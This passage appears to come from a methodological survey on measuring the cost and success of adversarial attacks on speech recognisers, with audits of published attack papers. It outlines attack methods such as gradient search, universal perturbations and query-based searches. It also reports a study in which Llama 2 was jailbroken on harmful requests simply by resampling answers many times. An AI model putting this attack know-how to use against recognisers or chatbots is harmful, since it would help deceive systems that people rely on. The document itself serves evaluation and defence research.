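Reporting only the median time of successful attempts makes an attack look faster than it is, because it leaves out the recordings on which the attack spent longest. In an invented example, an attack runs on ten recordings with a budget of 60 minutes each. Seven attempts succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the other three reach the limit. The table shows what the evaluator would report with this budget and two shorter ones.

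| Budget | Success rate | Median time, successes only | Median time, all attempts | Total time | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40% | 2.5 minutes | more than 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 3.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 180 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 70% | 4 minutes | 25 minutes | 280 minutes | 40 minutes |

The median time over successful attacks never exceeds 4 minutes, although a typical recording takes 25. Cutting the budget lowers this median without making the attack faster. An unscrupulous researcher could halve an attack's reported time by stopping slow searches early and reporting the lower success rate elsewhere.

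An attempt that reaches the time limit without succeeding adds the full limit to the total attack time. The evaluator knows only that it would have needed longer than the limit to succeed, and statisticians call such an observation censored. If more than half of the attempts succeeded, the evaluator can still calculate the median time to success over all attempts by ranking the censored ones after every success. The mean is unknown, and entering 60 minutes for each failure would underestimate it. If some attempts stopped early for unrelated reasons, such as a power cut, the Kaplan-Meier method can estimate the median from attempts with different limits.

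Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 87% of attempts and report a median of 37 seconds, but they don't say whether that median includes the 13% that reached the limit. If it does, half of all attempts succeeded within 37 seconds; if it covers only the successes, about 43% did. The difference is modest here because most attempts succeeded, but it would be large for an attack with a success rate of 35%.

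### Cost per success

The cost per success is the total spent on all attempts, plus any preparation, divided by the number of successes. For an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds and has no preparation cost, it equals

$$\bar t_s+\frac{1-p}{p}\,B,$$

where $\bar t_s$ is the mean time of the successful attempts, $p$ is the success rate and $B$ is the budget. In the example with a 60-minute budget, the successes took 14.3 minutes on average, and the failures added 25.7 minutes for each success, which makes 40.

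The second term, which counts failed searches, can be much larger than the first, which counts the successful one. With a success rate of 35% and a limit of 3,000 generations, Taori and colleagues spent about 5,570 generations on failed searches for every success. By the same calculation, Alzantot and colleagues spent about 75 iterations on failed searches per success. Carlini and Wagner had no failures, so each success took only the hour they spent on each example, though an attacker who accepted more noise could have stopped sooner.

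Cost per success is most useful when the recordings are interchangeable. Someone who needs any 100 altered recordings for an experiment can choose an attack with a low cost per success, even if it often fails, and discard the failures. Someone who needs to alter one particular recording can't do this, because an attack that fails on it may fail every time they repeat it. In the invented example, the attack has the lowest cost per success with a 5-minute budget, but it fails on six of the ten recordings.

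### Auditing a 1,980-fold speed-up

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, report one of the shortest attack times for a generator, at 0.0067 seconds per recording. They describe it as up to 1,980 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's method. They use a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress sound into a short series of numbers and turn those numbers back into sound. Their generator alters the numbers in a single pass.

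The attack targets audio classifiers, not recognisers that transcribe sentences. The 1,980-fold figure comes from one-second recordings of single words, which the classifier sorts into 35 classes. The other tests involved environmental sounds and speaker verification, in which a system checks who is talking. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to attack a speech recogniser, where the target may be a whole sentence.

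The table gives results for targeted attacks on the spoken words. FAPG and CGAN are earlier generators. The last column is the time divided by the success rate, excluding preparation time.

| Method | Iterations | Seconds per recording | Success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.951 | 3.6% | 26.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 10 | 2.488 | 12.6% | 19.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50 | 13.273 | 66.2% | 20.0 |
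| FAPG | one pass | 0.0153 | 80.8% | 0.019 |
| CGAN | one pass | 0.0158 | 93.6% | 0.017 |
| Codec generator | one pass | 0.0067 | 77.7% | 0.009 |

Once trained, all three generators are far faster than the iterative attacks, by more than differences in hardware could explain. The codec generator's speed advantage over the other generators is much smaller. It took a little under half as long as CGAN, but CGAN succeeded more often.

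The generator's reported speed-up depends on how many iterations the researchers gave the slower Carlini-Wagner attack. They gave it 50, a hundredth of the maximum that Carlini and Wagner allowed when attacking DeepSpeech. More iterations would have made the speed-up larger, but the Carlini-Wagner attack would probably also have succeeded more often.

The 24-fold reduction in latency that the abstract reports over other generators comes from the tests on speaker verification, as does the 18,900-fold speed-up over Carlini-Wagner claimed elsewhere in the paper. In those tests, Carlini-Wagner took 66.2 seconds, or 1.32 seconds per iteration, while projected gradient descent took 0.20 seconds per iteration. On the spoken words, both methods took about 0.25 seconds per iteration. If Carlini-Wagner had also matched projected gradient descent's time per iteration on speaker verification, the speed-up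 would have been about 2,800-fold. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't explain why Carlini-Wagner was so much slower per iteration in those tests.

Hardware may partly explain the difference in times. The experiments used two types of graphics card, an RTX 5000 Ada and an A10, but the paper doesn't report which methods ran on which. Some of the baseline times probably also include fixed overheads, such as loading a model. FGSM took 0.951 seconds for one step on the spoken words, while projected gradient descent averaged 0.249 seconds for a very similar step. The time of 0.0067 seconds is too short to include an overhead of that size.

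The generator took 0.0056 seconds on ten-second recordings of city scenes, less than on one-second words, although the codec had ten times as much sound to process. Fixed overhead may account for most of the time at this scale, or the tests may have used different graphics cards. The timer may also have stopped before the computation finished, which is a common mistake. A program sends work to the card and continues without waiting, so a timer measures the full computation only if the program is made to wait for the card to finish. A good benchmark makes the program wait, runs each method a few times before timing begins, and uses the same card and processes the same number of recordings at once for every method.

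The largest omission is preparation time. The researchers trained the generator on 80,000 recordings of spoken words, but they do not report how long it took to train it or choose its settings. They do report that CGAN's training collapsed on speaker verification, and failed runs like that one also use computing time.

The size of the test set gives a rough idea of how much the missing figure for training and tuning time matters. Attacking all 4,273 test recordings once would take about 15.7 hours with Carlini-Wagner and less than half a minute with the generator. If training and tuning the generator took more than 15.7 hours on similar hardware, Carlini-Wagner would have taken less time overall. For projected gradient descent, the threshold is 2.9 hours, although that attack succeeded on far fewer recordings.

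An attacker who wants to alter sound as it arrives cannot wait 13 seconds for each word, and may be willing to accept days of training to avoid the delay. Latency is the right measure for that purpose, but total time, including training, is more informative for an attacker with a collection of stored recordings.

The results tables from Bhattacharya and colleagues also don't report how much each attack distorted the sound. They limited how much FGSM and projected gradient descent could change each sample, but limited how much their generator could change the compressed numbers. Some of the generator's advantage in success rate could therefore come from having more freedom to alter the recording.

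### A fuller account

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* has a short section on computing that avoids several of these problems. For the feature-vocoder attack, it reports the number of steps (50), the time per recording, the GPU (one Nvidia L20) and the total time for the whole test. Readers can check these figures against each other, since attacking 999 recordings at about 10 seconds each takes about 2.8 GPU-hours. The researchers also estimate that loading the models, reading and writing files, and running the evaluation brought the total to about 4 GPU-hours, so an estimate based only on the time per recording would have missed nearly a third of it.

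These figures leave out the computing time spent choosing the settings, although the paper lists every value the researchers considered. For the feature-vocoder attack, they considered four perturbation sizes and four weights for sound quality, or 16 combinations. Trying all 16 on only 100 validation recordings would take about 4.4 GPU-hours, more than generating the final examples. For the muting attack, they considered nine combinations of length and loudness, and each may have required a new universal sound. For the experiments in Chinese, they also had to fine-tune a version of Whisper before building attacks on it.

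The paper gives no running times for the competing attacks, so readers can't tell how much of the feature-vocoder attack's advantage came from doing more computation in each of its 50 steps. The evaluator could supply these times by running every attack on the same card and logging each attempt's elapsed time, number of passes through each network, and success or failure. If the log also records when each success first occurred, other researchers can recalculate the success rate and the time and passes per success for any smaller budget without running the attacks again.

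## Plotting success against attack time and queries

If an attack succeeds on 35% of recordings within 3,000 rounds, all of those successes may have come in the first 100 rounds, or new ones may still have been appearing when the researchers stopped it. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded against the budget spent, which requires only one extra number per attempt.

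### Drawing the curve

That number is $T_i$, the budget that attempt $i$ had used when it first met the rule for success. With $n$ attempts, the share that succeeded within a budget $b$ is

$$S(b)=\frac{\text{number of attempts with }T_i\le b}{n}.$$

Failed attempts have no $T_i$, but they still count toward $n$ at every budget, so a curve can level off well below 100%. In the earlier example of ten searches with a 60-minute budget, the curve climbs to 40% in the first four minutes, stays flat until the twentieth minute and ends at 70%.

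*MixedTruth* (2026) used each long attack run to measure success at shorter query budgets too. Its target was a detector of synthetic speech, which is simpler than a recogniser. The researchers ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the detector's verdict, 2,000 times and saved each run at three query limits between 100 and 5,000. An attack whose step sizes depend on the planned number of iterations needs a separate run for each budget. If it shrinks its steps gradually over 5,000 iterations, its steps at iteration 500 are still large, whereas a run planned for 500 iterations would be making fine adjustments by then.

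The definition of success must include the distortion limit, because some attacks start with a loud sound that already fools the model and use their queries to make it less noticeable. HopSkipJump fooled the detector on nearly every input within 100 queries, but only 0.13% of the results also met the requirements for a valid attack, such as preserving the words and the speaker's voice. That share rose to 9.75% at 5,000 queries, while a curve that counted only fooled verdicts would stay flat near 100%. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) shows the same pattern for transcription. Six attacks all reached their targets in 10 out of 10 tests on every service, but their average signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 6 to 14 decibels.

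### When two curves cross

In a hypothetical example, attack A starts altering the recording at once, while attack B first uses queries to find which parts matter most.

| Query limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 48% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 62% | 88% |
| 200,000 | 63% | 97% |

A paper that limited attacks to 5,000 queries would report that A's success rate is 18 points higher than B's, while one that allowed 50,000 would report that B's is 26 points higher. Both results would be correct for their query limits. An operator who blocks accounts after 5,000 queries should worry more about A, whereas a researcher who wants to know how many recordings are vulnerable at all should use B.

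At some query budgets, the best attack may be a combination of two. Suppose an attacker runs A for 5,000 queries and then switches to B for up to 50,000 more. If the attacks fail independently, the combination succeeds on about 94% of recordings, compared with a little over 88% for B alone with the same total number of queries. If they fail on the same recordings, switching gains much less. The evaluator needs a log of every attempt to check whether the failures overlap, since the two curves don't show which recordings each attack failed on.

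The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether the horizontal axis shows time or queries. In tests by Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, GATAS used about 17 times as many queries per recording as the SMACK attack, but both took about 223 seconds.

### Success against iterations on Kaldi

Schönherr and colleagues published an early curve of this kind for their attack on Kaldi. In their test with random targets, they attacked 100 recordings of speech and 100 of music, checking for an exact match every 100 iterations, up to 5,000. The recorded iteration counts can therefore be up to 99 too high, which matters little for an attack that needs hundreds.

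They drew separate curves for three settings of λ, the number of decibels by which the perturbation could exceed the estimated hearing threshold. After 5,000 iterations, the number of failures ranged from 2 in 100, for speech at λ = 40, to 9 in 100, for music at λ = 0. Even a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the true failure rates were equal.

The abstract reports that the attack succeeds in up to 98% of cases and takes less than two minutes for a ten-second file, but these figures come from different points on the curve. The two minutes are for 500 iterations, while the 98% comes from the test that allowed 5,000, which would take up to about 20 minutes at the same speed. The mismatch may be small, since Schönherr and colleagues describe the success rate before 500 iterations as already very high, but a reader can't combine the two figures to get the time per successful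 attack.

They advise against going beyond 500 iterations, because each one can add noise. In another experiment on speech at λ = 40, the perturbation exceeded the hearing threshold by an average of 6.5 decibels after 500 iterations and 7.5 after 1,000. They found that raising λ often gave less distortion overall than running a stricter attack for longer. Because audible noise can vary at a fixed λ, an evaluator who wants a curve for one noise level has to record the noise at each success. Protopopov also found that the attack on wav2vec needed many more iterations when he put more weight on keeping the perturbation quiet.

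### Query-based attacks on DeepSpeech

The best-known results for black-box attacks on DeepSpeech come from a series of papers, each of which reports a large improvement over earlier work. It begins with Taori and colleagues, whose success rate of 35% after 3,000 generations had been 22% after 1,000. They measured distortion as the correlation between the original and altered waveforms, which averaged 94.6%. That sounds very quiet, but if the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of

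$$10\log_{10}\frac{r^2}{1-r^2},$$

which is only about 9 decibels for $r=0.946$.

*Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents SGEA, an attack that estimates gradients for a small batch of audio samples at a time and uses earlier results to choose the next batch. According to the abstract, SGEA raised the success rate from 35% to 98% and reduced the number of queries by 66%. The 35% matches the result from Taori and colleagues, and the 63-point gap is far too large to be due to chance if the test sets were similar in size.

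The 66% reduction in queries is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researchers treat the older attack's failures. Suppose an old attack succeeds on 35% of recordings, using 100,000 queries on average when it succeeds, and a new attack always succeeds with 80,000.

| How the average treats the old attack's failures | Old attack's average | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 100,000 | 20% |
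| Counts each at a limit of 300,000 | 230,000 | 65% |
| Counts each at a limit of 600,000 | 425,000 | 81% |

The same two attacks appear in every row. Plotting a curve for each would let readers compare them at any limit, so there would be no need to choose a single limit.

*Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a third attack, MGSA. They noticed that most samples in a recording barely affect the output, and only about 5% have a gradient at least 80% as large as the largest one. MGSA looks for these high-gradient samples with a Monte Carlo tree search, which splits the samples into groups, uses queries to estimate how much each group affects the output, and keeps dividing the promising groups. It then alters the selected samples and searches again.

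The researchers tested MGSA on 100 two-second clips from LibriSpeech and 100 from Common Voice, and counted an attack as failed after 300,000 queries. MGSA succeeded on 98% of the LibriSpeech clips and 99% of the Common Voice clips, a difference of one recording. The main test used short targets such as "OK Google" and "open the door". Compared with the best earlier methods, MGSA needed 27% fewer queries on average and had a signal-to-noise ratio 31% higher. Because decibels are logarithmic, a 31% rise doesn't correspond to a fixed reduction in noise. The earlier methods that usually succeeded, including SGEA, were all below 18 decibels, so the rise would be at most 5.6 decibels, which would reduce noise energy by a factor of between three and four.

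Wang, Zhang and colleagues also reran the attack from Taori and colleagues and found that it usually failed even after 300,000 queries. This roughly agrees with the original 35% success rate, since 3,000 generations would also come to 300,000 queries if each used 100, as in the attack's final stage.

The 66% and 27% query savings come from different tests, each with its own recordings, targets and limit, so they can't be multiplied to show that MGSA needs 75% fewer queries than the original attack. It is safer to conclude that the later attacks succeed far more often, and that MGSA does so with less noise than the others in its own test. Both SGEA and MGSA need the recogniser's output probabilities, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues say makes MGSA difficult to use on commercial recognisers that return only text.

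MGSA also provides a real example of crossing curves. The attack progressed more slowly at first with its tree search than with random choice of samples, because the search itself used queries. The version with the tree search needed fewer queries in total, since useful samples become rarer as the attack proceeds and random choice keeps missing them. By 50,000 queries, the success rate was 79% with the tree search and 71% with random choice. With a much smaller query limit, random choice might have had the higher success rate.

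### A curve for Whisper

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues (2026) plotted success against generations for two attacks on the smallest version of Whisper. One was GATAS, and the other used the same search but mixed random noise directly into the waveform. Each generation tested 100 candidate recordings, so the limit of 10,000 queries allowed 100 generations. A search stopped early if it changed at least half of the important words and kept the sound quality above a threshold.

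GATAS's curve rose faster, while the waveform attack's levelled off after about 20 generations. Both curves rose again near the end, to 98% for GATAS and 99% for the waveform attack, because the final success rate counted any change in the transcript. A search that had never met the stricter conditions could therefore be counted as a success when it ran out of generations.

The waveform attack averaged 7,039 queries. If almost all of its early stops came in the first 20 generations, before the curve levelled off, then only about 30% to 37% of its searches met the stricter conditions. GATAS averaged 5,067 queries, which means that at least 49% of its searches met them. The stricter rule therefore reverses the ranking by final success rate. An evaluator should draw a separate curve for each rule.

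The other two attacks in the comparison have no curves. SMACK always used 300 queries and projected gradient descent always used 200, because neither stopped at its first success. Both succeeded on every sentence, possibly long before the attack ended. Checking the transcript after each step, without stopping the attack, would have shown when each one first succeeded.

### Telling whether an attack has converged

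An attack has converged when a larger budget would no longer produce a meaningful number of new successes. The simplest check is to double the budget for the failed attempts and count how many then succeed. Taori and colleagues' attack had clearly not converged at 1,000 generations, since the next 2,000 added 13 successes to the first 22. It may not have converged at 3,000 either. They suggest that a few more iterations could raise the success rate, because most failed transcripts were only a few letters from the target.

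But those last letters may take a long time. Liu, Wan and colleagues timed white-box attacks on DeepSpeech and found that the last three letter corrections took 7.5%, 15.4% and 32.2% of the total time, or 55% altogether. An evaluator who stopped such an attack two-thirds of the way through would find many transcripts with one wrong letter and, under an exact-match rule, count them as failures. In the test by Taori and colleagues, the final transcripts were 2.3 edits from the target on average, which works out at about 3.5 for the failures alone. If their attack slowed down in the same way, the failures would have needed many more iterations to reach the target.

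It therefore helps to plot the character error rate of the unfinished attempts below the success curve. If the error rate is still falling, the attack is probably making progress that the success rate doesn't yet show.

A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues found that GATAS settled too early on poor solutions when each generation had fewer than 100 candidates. But a lack of progress can be misleading. When Schönherr and colleagues tried to hide one fixed sentence in speech at λ = 0, the word error rate against the target was 138% after 500 iterations and 129% after 1,000. In their test with random targets and up to 5,000 iterations, the same setting failed on no more than 9 of 100 recordings. The fixed sentence may have been harder than most of the random ones, but the extra iterations probably helped too.

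Loosening the distortion limit can reveal a broken search. With a very loose limit, an attack should succeed on almost any recording, so if the success rate stays at 60%, the cause is probably a flaw in the attack rather than the recogniser's resistance.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes an attack that tries to suppress part of Whisper's transcript. The researchers warn that their results for one model, small.en, may not be representative because they lacked the computing power to run the attack until it converged. Without that warning, a reader could mistake a weak result on small.en for evidence that the model is robust.

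The same mistake can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The next table gives invented success rates for one attack on a recogniser with and without a defence.

| Iterations | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 500 | 90% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 92% |

At 500 iterations, the defence seems to prevent two-thirds of the successful attacks, but at 5,000 it prevents very few. Reading across the table shows that the attack needs ten times as many iterations to reach 50% success, so the defence is better described as slowing the attack. The delay may be valuable against an attacker who pays for each query, but it matters little against one who has the model's weights and can leave a computer running overnight.

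Defences often slow attacks in this way, for example by adding randomness that the attacker has to average out over many passes. The budget for testing a defended recogniser should therefore be larger than what was enough without the defence. Even without a defence, the budget can greatly affect the failure rate. In the test of its settings, MGSA failed on 21% of recordings at 50,000 queries but on only 1% or 2% at 300,000.

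### Restarts, step sizes and equal tuning

When a search gets stuck, the attacker can start again from a different random perturbation. Schönherr and colleagues say that Carlini and Wagner's attack often does not converge from a single start, and that needing several is one reason it takes hours. For the success curve, $T_i$ should include every iteration spent on earlier starts. An attack that uses five runs of 1,000 iterations should therefore appear at the same point on the horizontal axis as one run of 5,000. Restarts help if the search is stuck, while a longer run helps if it is still improving.

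The best step size also depends on the iteration budget. In projected gradient descent, each iteration usually moves every audio sample by a fixed amount. If the distortion limit is 0.01 and the step is 0.0001, the perturbation needs at least 100 iterations to reach the limit, so an attack with 50 iterations can use at most half of the allowed distortion. Larger steps would let a short run use more of it but might overshoot in a long run. The success curves of two attacks that differ only in step size can therefore cross.

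Genetic attacks have a similar setting, the probability that each sample receives new random noise. Taori and colleagues compare it to a step size. If it is too low, the search can't escape a poor solution, and if it is too high, random changes undo earlier progress. Their attack raises the probability whenever the best score stops improving.

Researchers usually tune their own attack more carefully than its rivals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave MGSA and four competing methods the same learning rate, although the best rate for one method may be poor for another. They also tried different values for the tree search's settings, apparently on the same 200 clips they used for the final comparison. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues chose GATAS's population size in preliminary experiments but left SMACK and projected gradient descent with their original settings. SMACK's inventors designed it for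 older recognisers, so those settings may not suit Whisper.

Ziv and colleagues compared their universal attack with a standard one by running both for 1,000 iterations on the same graphics card with the same optimisation settings. This makes the computation easy to compare, but it gives only one point on each attack's curve, and the settings could still favour one attack.

A fairer procedure gives every attack the same tuning effort. The evaluator might try 20 combinations of settings for each attack on recordings outside the test set, then choose the best combination for each budget of interest. If that takes too much time or too many queries, the evaluator should at least tune the strongest competing attack, since the main claim usually depends on that comparison.

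### Repeated attempts

Repeating an attack is another way to spend a larger budget, and its benefit depends on how the chance of success varies between recordings. If recording $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of yielding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p_i)^K.$$

The overall success rate is the average of this over all recordings. The table shows three invented groups of recordings, each with a 10% success rate on the first try.

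| Chance of success on each try | 1 try | 2 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every recording | 10% | 19% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% for half of them, zero for the rest | 10% | 18% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% for one in ten, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A success rate for single tries can't distinguish the three groups, so nobody can calculate the rate for ten tries from it.

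Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated this with chatbots. They gave Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 answers to each at many randomness settings. The average success rate for one try stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded. Small chances matter over many tries because even a 5% chance per try gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 49.

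In a second experiment, they sent 160 requests to one Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With 50 tries each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had a reported success rate of 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%, although a different judge scored the published results. Much of these methods' apparent effectiveness may therefore come from the number of tries.

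Attacks on speech recognisers need a similar control when they make thousands of queries and stop at the first success. If an untargeted attack can try 10,000 altered versions of a recording, the evaluator should try 10,000 versions with fresh random noise at the same loudness, and count the control as successful if any of them meets the success rule. Trying only one random noise per recording would be too weak a control, particularly when any change in the transcript counts as a success.

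Resending the same file usually achieves nothing, because a recogniser that always picks the most likely text gives a nearly identical answer each time. Independent tries require new random starts, new perturbations or changes in how the sound reaches the microphone.

Studies of audio language models have found that the success rate of jailbreaks rises in a fairly regular pattern as the attacker tries more random variations of a spoken request. Attacks on transcription follow no comparable general pattern. Their curves level off at different success rates and after very different numbers of queries, depending on the attack, the target and how success is defined, so extending a curve beyond the largest budget tested is guesswork.

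An evaluator can measure the effect of repetition directly by making, say, ten independent attempts on each recording. If $c$ of $m$ attempts succeed on a recording, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes at least one success is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If one of ten attempts on a recording succeeds, this gives a success rate of 10% for one try and 50% for five. Averaging over the recordings gives the overall success rate for any number of tries up to ten. The number of successes on each recording shows whether attacks fail by chance or fail every time on the same recordings.

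## Choosing how much speech to build a reusable attack from

In a per-recording attack, the attacker chooses only how much effort to put into each recording. Someone building a universal perturbation or a generator has to choose both how long to optimise and how many recordings to include in the construction set. Researchers often change both at once, because going through a larger set takes longer, and then cannot tell which change improved the attack.

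### Fitting one sound to many recordings

To build a universal perturbation, the attacker minimises the average loss over the $n$ recordings in the construction set:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Each iteration usually estimates this average from a small batch of $b$ recordings. After $I$ iterations, the attacker has made $Ib/n$ passes through the full set of $n$ recordings.

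Neekhara and colleagues used a greedy version of this procedure. They skipped any recording whose transcript the current perturbation already spoiled. For each remaining recording, they searched for the smallest extra sound that would spoil the transcript, added it to the perturbation and trimmed the result to the distortion limit. They repeated this until the success rate on separate validation recordings reached a chosen level.

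An attacker who tests a perturbation on the recordings used to build it will overestimate its success, because the perturbation may depend on accidental features of those recordings, such as the position of a pause. In an extreme case, Lu and colleagues built five perturbations, each from a single recording, to make an encoder-decoder recogniser output nothing. On average, these worked on 0.7% of LibriSpeech's clean test set and 2.7% of its harder one. A perturbation built from all 281,241 training recordings worked on more than 99% of both.

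Attacks on simpler tasks need less data. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a classifier that sorts environmental sounds into ten classes. Perturbations built from one clip changed the classifier's output on an average of 70% of unseen clips.

They also compared a greedy method with one that minimises a loss over batches of recordings. The table shows their untargeted results for spoken commands and for the environmental-sound classifier with the largest gap of the five they tested.

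| Task | Construction set | Method | Success on construction set | Success on unseen clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 1,000 clips | greedy | 91.1% | 41.2% |
| Environmental sounds | 1,000 clips | batch | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Spoken commands | 3,000 clips | greedy | 90.1% | 83.4% |
| Spoken commands | 3,000 clips | batch | 91.0% | 87.5% |

Both methods stopped once they succeeded on 90% of the construction set, so the figures for that set are almost useless for comparing them. The greedy method probably generalised worse because it ignores clips it has already fooled and pushes the others only just past the point where the answer changes. Loudness may also have contributed, since the batch method's perturbation for the environmental sounds was about 5 decibels louder. On another of the five classifiers, though, the batch method produced a quieter perturbation and still did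 better on unseen clips.

### What 5,000 recordings achieved on DeepSpeech

Neekhara and colleagues drew 5,000 recordings at random from the 400,000 in Common Voice. The limits in the table appear to be on the scale of 16-bit audio, where the largest possible sample value is 32,767.

| Limit on each sample | Average peak relative to speech | Success on construction set | Success on unseen recordings | Gap |
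|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 57.46% | 56.13% | 1.3 points |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.78% | 72.49% | 0.3 points |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 83.27% | 80.47% | 2.8 points |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.52% | 89.06% | 0.5 points |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 90.60% | 88.24% | 2.4 points |

The gaps between success on the construction set and on unseen recordings are small, so the perturbations barely overfitted. Enlarging a construction set usually lowers success on the set itself and raises it on unseen recordings until the two rates meet. At a limit of 200, they would meet between 80.5% and 83.3%, so more speech of the same kind would probably add less than three points unless it also helped the search itself. By comparison, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 added 24 points.

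The scores on unseen recordings may be slightly too high, because the final test may have used the same validation recordings that the researchers used to decide when to stop and to tune one setting. Any effect is probably small, since a single perturbation is hard to fit closely to a large set of recordings. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping a third set for the final score.

The researchers also plotted success on unseen recordings against the size of the construction set, at a limit of 200. They write that 1,000 recordings were enough for a success rate of 80.47%, but their main table has the same figure for 5,000 recordings. Two different perturbations are unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so one of the set sizes is probably a mistake. The text and the table also disagree about the success rate at the lowest limit, which suggests they come from different versions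 of the experiment.

We can safely conclude that between 1,000 and 5,000 recordings gave about 80% success, and that the attack didn't need most of Common Voice. These figures don't show how much the last 4,000 recordings added. Even a correct curve of success against dataset size would leave the cause of any improvement uncertain, because a larger set also gives the greedy method more chances to update the perturbation on each pass.

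### More data or longer optimisation

*SoundBreak* is the most direct test of this question. Hussain and colleagues attacked VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos, and conclude that longer optimisation helps more than a larger dataset. An appendix lists nine runs, all optimised to make the right answer less likely. Each iteration used one sample, so the number of passes through the dataset is the number of iterations divided by the dataset size.

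| Samples in construction set | Iterations | Passes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 121 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | 64.07% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 372 | 87.00% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 10.27% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 78.82% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 93.15% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 1.93% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 20 | 73.64% |

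The results support the first half of the conclusion well. At each of the three set sizes with more than one run, success rose every time the researchers optimised for longer. If optimising for longer made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing this pattern at all three sizes would be 1 in 72.

The runs don't support a general claim about how dataset size affects success. At 200,000 iterations, success rose from 64% with 1,000 samples to 79% with 10,000, then fell to 2% with 20,000. To show that small sets can do better, the researchers compare 1,000 samples at 372,000 iterations (87%) with 20,000 samples at 200,000 (2%), but the first run was also nearly twice as long. With 400,000 iterations, the 20,000 samples reached 74%, which cuts the small set's lead from 85 points to 13.

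In the four shorter runs on the larger sets, the success rate followed the number of passes through the data more closely than the number of iterations. With both 10,000 and 20,000 samples, success was about 2% after 10 passes and 74% to 79% after 20, although the larger set had twice as many iterations each time. But the number of passes can't explain the results on the smaller sets, where success was only 37% after 121 passes and 10% after 150.

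The run with 2,000 samples fits neither pattern. It had more iterations than the runs with 1,000 samples (64% success) and 10,000 samples (79%), yet it succeeded on only 10% of questions. Either chance can change a run's result by tens of percentage points, or the runs differed in some way the list doesn't include.

The result with 2,000 samples could be due to chance, because each row is a single run and the results are sensitive to initialisation. Using the same random seeds for every run doesn't remove chance from comparisons between set sizes, since each set has different samples in a different order. Other attacks seem to vary less. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of 50.5% on DeepSpeech with a spread of 6.5 points, which would not be enough to explain the result with 2,000 samples.

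The training schedule could explain more. Hussain and colleagues stopped a run when its loss had not improved for ten passes. Ten passes is 10,000 iterations with 1,000 samples but 200,000 with 20,000 samples, which is the entire length of the shorter 20,000-sample run. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each iteration moves the perturbation, either when the loss stopped improving or gradually over the planned length of the run. With the gradual method, a 10-pass run is not equivalent to the first half of a 20-pass run. The list of runs doesn't include the schedule used for each. At least two runs must have had unusual settings, because they lasted 200 and 372 passes and the stated maximum was 150.

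The odd run also weakens the paper's conclusion that attacks on the audio encoder are the strongest. The main comparison uses that run's 10.27% success rate for this objective, while changing the encoder's output succeeded on 89.12% of questions. But the objective that scored 10.27% reached 93.15% with 10,000 samples and 500,000 iterations, so part of its disadvantage came from the choice of run. The best amount of data may also differ between objectives, and the nine runs cover only one objective.

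The effect of distortion is also unknown. Even the strictest limit in these experiments was about 50 times as high as Neekhara and colleagues' limit of 200. Under such a loose limit, a perturbation may keep getting louder as the optimisation continues, which would raise success for a reason unrelated to learning from the samples. The researchers don't report how loud the perturbation was in each run. Loudness alone doesn't guarantee success, however. The very loud perturbation from the 2,000-sample run spoiled nearly every Whisper transcript, yet VideoLLAMA2 still answered most questions correctly.

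That result also shows why the nine runs are a poor guide to speech recognition. VideoLLAMA2 can often answer from the picture when the sound is useless, and the test questions were multiple-choice. A recogniser has only the sound and has to produce a whole sentence. The runs are good evidence that an attack can fail because the researchers stopped too early, but they are not a basis for deciding how many recordings to use against Whisper.

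### Set sizes for newer speech models

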